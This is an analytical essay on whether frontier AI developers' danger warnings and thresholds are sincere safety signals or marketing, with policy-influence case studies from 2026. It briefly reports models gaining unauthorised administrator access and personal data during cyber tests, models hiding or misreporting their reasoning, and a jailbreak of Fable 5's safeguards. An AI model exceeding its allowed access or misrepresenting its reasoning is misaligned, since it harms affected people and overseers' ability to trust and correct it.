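In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic, the company asking everyone to slow down, is currently ahead. Anthropic was preparing to go public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but disagrees about who should decide on the remedy. Neely adds that a regulated company proposing a threshold tends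 to set it "where the proposer can clear it".

### Duties that fall on their proposers

Anthropic's best answer to the charge that it wants to burden small competitors is that it would be among the first companies to bear the duties it proposes. Its thresholds leave out almost every start-up. Lawfare noted that Amodei repeatedly stresses the need to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. If Anthropic had wanted to burden these companies, it would have had little reason to raise its suggested revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million, or to propose fines that grow with revenue.

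Anthropic has also accepted some of the duties before any law requires them. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and, according to Parekh, follows a 14-day version of the speed limit, a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. A two-week wait matters little to a company whose rivals are months behind, but considerably more if they are only weeks behind. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though this is the company's own account.

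This reply works well against the claim that Anthropic is trying to crush start-ups. It is weaker against the objections of open developers, because a company can be large enough to cross the threshold and still be unable to recall a model it has published. It also doesn't address the complaints about the October draft, because the provisions most useful to Anthropic concerned how easily anyone could stop a model and which state laws would remain in force, not who was above the threshold.

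A Massachusetts case shows why those provisions deserve as much attention as the threshold. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic split from other technology firms over a state bill that would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. If Anthropic supported the bill, it was accepting a duty that its competitors resisted. But the federal draft it circulated would have barred Massachusetts from imposing that duty and required about two evaluations a year instead of three.

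## Threshold announcements as safety signal and as marketing

A developer that asks lawmakers to regulate dangerous models usually implies that its own models are among the most dangerous. Suppose a developer called Alder announces that its model Heron has reached the capability threshold for biological weapons. Health officials learn that more people may soon be able to make these weapons. A drug company learns from the same announcement that Heron is unusually good at laboratory biology. Investors may conclude that Alder is ahead of its rivals, and researchers looking for a job may want to work there.

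All of them may be right, because customers want to buy the same skill that makes Heron dangerous. But none of them can tell from the announcement alone whether Alder is worried enough to give something up.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

A costly signal is a statement or act that is credible because someone who did not mean it would have too much to lose. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. It can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a taxi passenger gives the driver an address. An AI company shares some interests with the public, but it also wants sales, so its listeners have reason to ask what it gave up by issuing a warning.

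Say that a precaution costs a company c, that looking careful earns it B in sales, recruits and goodwill, and that the company would pay v for the extra safety even if nobody noticed. It takes the precaution if B + v is greater than c. For a company that cares nothing about safety, v is zero, so it acts only if B alone is greater than c. The precaution therefore reveals real concern only when

B < c < B + v

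Suppose that delaying Heron would cost Alder $500 million and that looking careful would earn it $200 million. If Alder values the extra safety at $400 million, it will delay, because the total benefit of $600 million exceeds the cost. A cynical company that placed no value on the extra safety would not delay, because it would lose $300 million. But if customers began to reward caution with $700 million in extra sales, both companies would delay, so observers could infer little about a company's motive from even a very expensive precaution if the reward for it was larger.

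When judging an announcement, it helps to ask whether the company gave up revenue or time, whether outsiders could check the claim, whether the company had committed itself beforehand, and whether it would have acted the same way without a threshold.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell how much a company has given up for safety. A company may say it delayed a model for safety when the cause was late chips, and only the company knows when it would otherwise have launched. Outside checks matter because a false claim is risky only if someone can expose it. Sometimes outsiders can confirm that a model is powerful but not that its safeguards work.

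A company that commits to a threshold in advance has less freedom to define danger in whatever way suits it. If Alder promises in January to hold back any model that doubles novices' success, and its model Heron does so in June, Alder must either hold Heron back or publicly break its promise. But the threshold may not have changed what the company did. If Alder is short of chips and would have limited access to Heron anyway, its announcement presents a shortage as restraint.

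### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT agent

| Announcement | Claim | Action | Known cost | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | The model could produce disinformation and spam | Published smaller versions first, and the full model in November | No lost sales, since OpenAI had no commercial product | Other researchers built similar models |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The company could not rule out that the model had reached its lower threshold for biological weapons | Released the model with ASL-3 protections | Filters and security, but no announced delay | They could try to break the filters, but not repeat the company's full assessment |
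| OpenAI on ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | The company would treat the model as High in biology, as a precaution | Released the model with extra safeguards | Much the same as for Opus 4 | Much the same as for Opus 4 |
| Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's capabilities had increased greatly | Gave access only to selected partners | Wider sales until the public version came out | Partners reported thousands of security flaws |

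OpenAI lost little by withholding GPT-2, a text generator, and a company in its position could have done the same whether or not it was worried. OpenAI also had no published threshold, so nobody could say what test result would have led it to release the full model immediately. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes OpenAI as promoting the model's ability while withholding it, and notes that people greeted its successors with enthusiasm. The episode shows that a company can issue a warning that proves too pessimistic and suffer no obvious commercial harm. It doesn't prove that the warning was promotion, because OpenAI could not know in 2019 how people would use such models.

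By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published thresholds and said what they would do when a model reached one. Their decisions about Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent followed these commitments, which makes them stronger safety signals than the GPT-2 case. But both companies still sold the models. They paid for the filters and risked annoying biologists by blocking their legitimate questions.

A company's statement that it cannot rule out a danger is also hard to refute. An outsider would have to show that the model cannot help a novice, which the company could not do. The claim is somewhat more believable because two rivals reached similar conclusions within two months, but each had a reason not to rate its model below the other's. If a company calls its model harmless when its rival's needs special protection, customers may think the company is behind, and safety researchers may think it is careless.

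Announcing that a model is dangerous also advertises the model. Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers is a more convincing sign of candour, because failed filters give customers no reason to choose a supplier.

### What silence signals

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, the same month as ChatGPT agent, without publishing a safety report. It published one in August. During those weeks, outsiders had to guess what the company's silence meant.

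In theory, customers should take a company's silence about its safeguards as a bad sign. Suppose four companies can prove at no cost how well their safeguards work, and their scores are 9, 7, 5 and 3. The company with 9 publishes its score. Customers then assume the three silent companies average 5, so the company with 7 publishes too. The assumed average for the remaining two falls to 4, so the company with 5 also publishes. Only the company with 3 stays silent, and customers can infer that its safeguards are the worst.

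This reasoning fails when tests are expensive and outsiders cannot check the results. A company may be silent because its model is weak and it has nothing to report, because it never tested a strong model, or because it tested one and disliked the results. Many customers care only about performance and won't ask about the tests. Regulators and journalists also have more material to use against a company that publishes alarming findings than against one that publishes nothing.

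Laws such as SB 53 reduce this penalty for being candid by requiring every large developer to report when it releases a frontier model. But Kaplan's disclosure showed that a developer can keep a leading model below the compute threshold, which makes any report voluntary again.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more with Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, its published safety report, Anthropic wrote that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available. On one test of searching very long texts, for example, Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent, compared with 38.7 per cent for Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic let a limited set of partners use the model for defensive cybersecurity.

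According to TechSpot, about 150 organisations received the model under a programme called Project Glasswing and reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Their reports are outside evidence that the model was powerful, and an attacker could use the same ability to break in. The total doesn't show how many of the flaws an older or cheaper model would have found. Measuring that would require giving several models the same code and the same amount of time.

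On a podcast, Altman called the limited release of Claude Mythos "fear-based marketing" and an excuse for Anthropic to consolidate its technology and power. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* adds that OpenAI was following the same approach. Altman runs Anthropic's closest rival and risked nothing by making the remark, so it too is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

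Some developers suspected that Mythos Preview was too expensive to run for everyone and that Anthropic presented this business constraint as a safety decision, according to *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback*. They also pointed to what open-source models could already do.

Anthropic later released Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards, to the public. According to *Behold Mythos!*, both cost about half as much as Mythos Preview and twice as much as Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, so Mythos Preview had cost about four times as much as Opus 4.8. Its high price and the lower price of its successors both fit the idea that computing costs had limited the first release.

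But computing costs don't explain why Fable blocks requests about security, biology and chemistry. Safety is a better explanation, because Anthropic gives up some sales by routing those requests to the older Opus 4.8. Fable also blocks requests related to distillation and gives worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. These restrictions protect the public from misuse, but they also protect Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic seems to have had both safety and business reasons, though the evidence isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

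Anthropic attributed the restriction to the size of the jump in capability, not to a particular threshold. A voluntary decision is better evidence of the company's motives than compliance with a rule would have been. But it is weaker evidence that thresholds restrain developers, because Anthropic apparently held the model back without needing one.

### What Anthropic gave up in 2026, and what it took back

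On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the models against theft and improve their alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no safety incident caused the delay. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It was moving more than 100 additional employees into safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

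Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model raised revenue by 20 per cent, an illustrative figure, a six-week delay would cost the company roughly $1.6 billion.

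The possible reward is about as large. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, reported that the company had already told prospective shareholders about a pretraining delay of more than a month, apparently the same one. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the share sale. If a reputation for care had raised the share price by 2 per cent, it would have added about $1.6 billion. Nobody knows whether it did, and some investors may have seen the delay as a reason to pay less, since Anthropic warned them that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue growth.

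Outsiders also cannot confirm that training would have started in November. Constantin writes that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI speeding up research, although its filing to investors was less definite. Anthropic's policy did not require a delay while competitors were close behind, so the company seems to have chosen to wait and might not do so next time.

Anthropic had promised to hold back regardless of what other developers did, but dropped that promise in February 2026. In the same month, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

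A company can break a voluntary promise without paying a fine, so the promise binds it only if customers, investors or employees would punish the company for breaking it. Investors evidently did not punish Anthropic for weakening its promises. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when the company replaced numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and lowered it again to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation kept rising. Its fast-growing sales probably explain most of that rise, but any reduction in value from the weaker promises was too small to notice.

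Evidence also suggests that competition influenced Anthropic's plans after Amodei began calling for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported in September, citing three sources, that the company was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. This does not mean Anthropic rushed a release, but if the account is right, a rival's launch was one of the factors it weighed in deciding on timing.

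### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares to the American public has to tell buyers what could go wrong. In its filing, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the discussion of risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28 per cent. The share in SpaceX's filing was about 15 per cent.

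The State of AI argues that the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus deserve more weight than its earlier ones. For five years, talk of existential risk had done the company little harm and had helped set it apart as the lab that cared about safety. In a prospectus, managers state what they believe could go wrong, and investors can sue if the statement misleads them.

But that liability mostly encourages companies to list more risks. Shareholders who lose money can complain that a company left out a risk, but they have much less reason to complain that it listed one that never happened, so lawyers tend to include everything. Including human extinction in a long list is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's managers expect it, and the length of the list is even weaker evidence.

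Mowshowitz read the filing and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from most of the press. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. If he is right, Anthropic expected alarming talk to put investors off, which counts against the theory that it uses such talk to attract them.

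Specific admissions are more informative than general warnings. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, gained administrator access, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. A cynic could still read this admission as a boast about hacking skill. That reading is less plausible for Anthropic's warning that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", or for its statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

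Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day. This doesn't establish whether the warnings helped or hurt the price. Anthropic had been making similar statements for years, so buyers had already taken them into account, and nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had said less about the risks.

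The filing also shows how Anthropic's business could conflict with its warnings. The company said its success depended largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Amodei asked Congress for speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would accept a limit that applied to everyone but would not slow down alone.

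Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' interests. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests judging this by whether the people who can pause a release keep that authority after the company misses a revenue target. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust might not be able to protect a pause that they wanted to end.

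### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

Amodei wants safety to be commercially attractive because he thinks a successful company can make safer practices normal across the industry by adopting them first, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. By his account, after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the press.

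Amodei wants to raise B, the reward for looking careful, until even a company with no interest in safety finds caution profitable. If he succeeds, the public gets more precautions but learns less from them about companies' motives. Good filters are still useful when a company applies them only to win customers, but the company may drop them when customers stop paying attention, and it has little reason to add protections that nobody can see.

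Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension, but that its record still supports the approach. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to lead, because it treats commercial success as a means of making AI safer. It may still be true, but outsiders have reason to want evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's safety practices and not just its speed.

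That evidence is ambiguous. Many developers now have safety frameworks like Anthropic's, but Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could also explain the similarity. OpenAI's move towards restricted releases after Mythos Preview fits Amodei's account, because a rival adopted a cautious practice soon after Anthropic did. It also fits the view that OpenAI wanted the kind of attention a restricted release had attracted. A better test would be whether other companies adopt a precaution that costs money and attracts no headlines, before any government asks for it.

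### Promotion or sincere warning

Those who see the warnings as promotion argue that calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Almost every software company says its product is impressive, and customers discount the claim, but newspapers will report that a company considers its product too powerful to release. Ortutay observes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The timing adds to the suspicion, since Anthropic was warning about its technology while preparing to sell shares in the company and spending heavily to build more of the technology.

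Those who see the warnings as sincere can point to the delayed training and the lost sales of Mythos Preview. A company that calls its models dangerous also gives officials grounds to restrict them, and Fortune (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had to send senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control. Separately, the firm's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose led to a ban on federal use. In its filing, Anthropic said the dispute could cause significant damage to its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. These consequences came from limits on use, not a capability threshold, but they make it less likely that the company's talk of safety is only for show.

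Employees' reported private views suggest that the public warnings are not pure marketing. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and found that staff are more worried in private than their employers are in public. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and some want training to stop. Researchers said that some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it.

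The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so their number doesn't show how common the fear is. Employees may also own shares, and investors could be pleased to hear that the companies have much more powerful models in reserve. But a model that nobody can safely release earns little from the public, and employees trying to promote their firms probably wouldn't have said they fear executives will choose profits over safety. The evidence that many staff are sincere is therefore stronger than the evidence that the decision-makers are. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

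Both views can be true, because an announcement goes to several audiences and people within a company can support it for different reasons. At Alder, the head of biology may want to delay Heron because a mistake could kill thousands, while the head of sales likes the idea of a product too powerful for ordinary customers, and both can agree on the full text of the announcement.

A developer may also need both reasons to delay a release. Suppose that delaying Heron costs Alder $500 million, that looking careful will earn it $300 million, and that it values the extra safety at $300 million. Neither reason is enough on its own, but together they come to $600 million, so Alder delays. Its warning is sincere, but it would not have delayed Heron without the marketing benefit. If a rival launches a better model and the cost of the delay rises to $700 million, Alder will release Heron, even though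 its head of biology is as worried as before.

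## What policy outcomes show about the influence of thresholds

Legislators also hear developers' warnings and read their proposals. When a law later resembles what a company asked for, the company may have persuaded legislators, the same experts may have advised both, or legislators may have reached the same conclusion on their own.

A match between what a developer requested and what a legislature adopted is stronger evidence of influence if it would be unlikely without influence. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, asks for a revenue threshold of $500 million and the legislature adopts it. Legislators who followed Alder's advice might choose that figure nine times in ten, while legislators who had never heard from Alder might choose it three times in ten because it is a round number. The match is then three times as likely with influence as without it, so an observer who had thought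 the chance of influence was 50 per cent should raise it to 75 per cent. If Alder had asked for $430 million and the legislature had adopted that, the same observer could be almost 99 per cent sure of influence, because independent legislators might choose that figure only one time in a hundred.

Most of the figures in frontier AI laws are round numbers, so a law can match a paper's figure without having been influenced by it. Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 operations as an example three months before President Biden's order adopted it, but anyone who wanted a power of ten just above the training compute of the largest models of 2023 would have chosen the same number.

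Advice can also reach legislators indirectly. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Ziosi et al. trace the law's "trust but verify" approach to the California Report, and think SB 53 in turn inspired the New York and Illinois laws. The Illinois law could therefore resemble Anthropic's practices even if nobody from Anthropic had contact with Illinois legislators.

### Seventeen interviews about influence

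*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on 17 expert interviews about how the industry influences American AI policy. The researchers spoke in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. They approached nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

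| Channel | How it works | Interviews that identified it as important |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet policymakers at private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or collaborate with researchers and so steer research | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release only what helps them | 9 |
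| Status | Policymakers defer to technical expertise or want to be close to famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies sponsor articles and events or build ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money, speaking invitations or other favours | 4 |

Agenda-setting, the most common answer, is also the hardest to detect in a law's text. One think-tank executive thought that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. If legislators already think of AI safety in terms of thresholds and company frameworks, a developer doesn't need to ask for either, so comparing lobbying letters with the final bill would miss this influence.

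A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared such arguments to debating the military over its own statistics. The companies know more and can produce more numbers. This gives them a bigger advantage in a dispute over whether a threshold belongs at 10^25 or 10^26 operations than in one over whether they should set their own safety standards.

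Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of those doubted that legal barriers mattered when a training run might cost a billion dollars. But the former staffer also said that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic praised SB 53 for formalising what responsible laboratories already do, which would fit this motive but also a sincere belief in the practices.

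Despite their concerns, most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues use a demanding definition of capture, which requires both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. A law that serves the public interest therefore doesn't qualify, even if a company lobbied for it.

The interview counts show in how many conversations people identified a channel as important, not how often it changed a law. The sample was not random, and the list may have prompted people to raise channels they would not otherwise have mentioned. The interviews also took place before any of the American frontier laws passed. Most importantly, an interviewee may know that a lobbyist met a senator but not what the senator would have done without the meeting.

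Lobbying figures have the same weakness, because they measure companies' effort rather than its results. Wei and colleagues cite separate counts in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77 per cent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year.

### What developers asked for and what they got

Evidence of influence is strong if a company made a specific request and legislators then changed the text to meet it, with no equally good alternative explanation. It is suggestive if the text matches the request but legislators had other reasons to write it that way. It is absent if legislators ignored the request or changed the text in the opposite direction. By this standard, the strength of the evidence varies even between provisions of a single law.

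| Law | What companies sought | What happened | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No automatic "high-risk" label for general-purpose models | Legislators created two separate tiers for them | Suggestive |
| EU AI Act | A higher compute threshold | Legislators chose 10^25, a tenth of the American figure | Absent |
| SB 1047 | Weaker enforcement before any harm occurs | Legislators narrowed it | Strong |
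| SB 1047 | No law at all, in some companies' case | The governor vetoed the bill | Suggestive |
| SB 53 | Rules based on companies' own frameworks | Legislators required such frameworks | Suggestive |
| SB 53 | A revenue cutoff of about $100 million | Legislators chose $500 million | Absent |
| RAISE Act | The same rules in different places | Legislators adopted California's definitions | Suggestive |

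**The EU AI Act.** In 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. TIME published the paper the next year, when OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private.

The final Act puts general-purpose models in two separate tiers instead of its high-risk category. The basic tier is consistent with OpenAI's request, but the stricter tier covered OpenAI's best model, GPT-4, from the start because it exceeded the compute threshold. Legislators also had their own reason to treat these models separately, since the high-risk category depends on how people use AI and a general-purpose model has no single use.

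Mistral, a French start-up, also opposed strict rules for such models, as did the French and German governments. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. A company backed by a national government has an unusual advantage in Brussels because that government helps negotiate the law. It is hard to tell how much Mistral persuaded the French government and how much the government already wanted to protect a national champion.

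Another interviewee described industry attempts to raise the compute threshold and widen the exemption for open-source models. The threshold of 10^25 is not evidence that the attempt to raise it worked. It might have been even lower without the lobbying, but nobody has shown that.

SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, is the clearest case in which changes to a bill matched a developer's request. Anthropic asked legislators in a letter to drop a planned state agency and limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. The amended bill dropped the agency and narrowed that power. These changes concerned enforcement, and the compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations.

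Other developers, including OpenAI, opposed the bill even after the amendments. The governor vetoed it and criticised its focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. This objection resembles the technical case against compute thresholds. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on large models and large developers, so he probably did not veto the earlier bill because of its threshold alone. SB 53's lighter duties, the industry's reduced opposition and the advice of the California Report are plausible reasons why he signed it.

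Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic was already doing something very similar, but this only suggests that it influenced the law, because the state's expert advisers had recommended a similar approach. The law also covers fewer companies than Anthropic wanted, because it has no spending test and its revenue threshold is five times the figure in the company's 2025 proposal.

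OpenAI asked California to harmonise its rules with federal and international ones, so that developers could comply with those instead. SB 53 partly did so. It lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirement by complying with approved federal rules, but they cannot replace their California framework by signing the European code. A legislature might include the incident-reporting provision without any lobbying, to avoid requiring two reports on the same incident.

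New York's 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the fines, which suited companies that wanted lighter and more uniform rules. But New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and stricter wording on what a framework must describe. If companies had dictated the amendment, they would probably have removed these differences too.

A political group funded partly by the technology industry also campaigned against Alex Bores, the law's sponsor in the state assembly, when he ran for Congress. The campaign is good evidence that some in the industry wanted to punish him for such laws, but it does not show that the spending produced the amendment. The campaign's main effect may be to discourage legislators elsewhere from introducing similar bills, which a comparison of bills with final laws cannot detect. In 2023, the venture capital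 firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

### How one announcement led to a federal order

State legislators chose a threshold and then waited for models to cross it. In 2026 the federal government instead responded to particular models before it had settled how to identify those that needed attention.

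The best evidence that a developer's capability claim can prompt government action is the response to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic announced the model and restricted access to selected partners. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell then called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about the model's apparent ability to find security flaws. Plans for a presidential order on AI and cybersecurity followed. However, Anthropic had not said that it restricted access because the model crossed a particular threshold. Officials also did not have to rely only on Anthropic's word, since large banks and technology companies had access to the model.

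President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The delay reportedly followed calls to the president from David Sacks and technology company leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

He signed a revised version on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, compares the two texts. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30, so they got 60 days of the 76-day cut they wanted. The reported calls and the direction of the change make influence likely, but Trump's own worry about China would also explain a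 shorter review.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains a capability threshold. It directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination. Developers can ask whether a model is covered. The order contains no mention of training compute or revenue.

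When a threshold and its test are classified, a developer cannot train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers do not learn which abilities worry the government most. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

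Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, which made participation voluntary and specified that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

### The June letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power. In a letter dated 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

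The letter did not cite a capability threshold. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The department had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

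Accounts differ on what triggered the White House's action. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then called Bessent and other officials. A researcher at the British government's AI Security Institute had also announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Sacks said Amodei had declined a White House request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, but Anthropic disputed his account.

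Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak.

In each account, the trigger was a weakness in Fable's safeguards, not a new discovery about the underlying model's capability. Anthropic had already said the model was capable when it added the safeguards. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the government seems to have enforced an acceptability threshold, but it never stated how strong the safeguards had to be. Anthropic replied that a jailbreak adds little risk over the baseline if it only unlocks what other models already offer.

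Anthropic's earlier warnings may plausibly have made officials quicker to believe that a jailbreak was dangerous, but no official has said on record that this was the reason for the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it. Members of Congress asked the department which criteria it had used and whether it would send similar letters to other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

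The department partly reversed the order on 26 June by allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). It lifted the remaining controls four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for future models (*Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post).

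Anthropic had asked for a law letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. The government instead blocked Anthropic's two newest models without such a law or process, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company controls AI policy.

### A review framework that nobody could read

OpenAI soon accepted a restriction as well. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

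The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a request is no longer voluntary when a company has just seen what happened to its rival. OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, which supports this argument. But OpenAI described the request as part of its continuing work with the government, and it may have had its own reasons to cooperate. In either case, OpenAI changed its release plan although GPT-5.6 had not crossed any public threshold.

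The June order also required a voluntary review framework, which officials finished by 1 August. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House briefing a few days later. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the companies wrote the framework. However, the order had told officials to design it with developers, and the companies were already taking part in similar evaluations.

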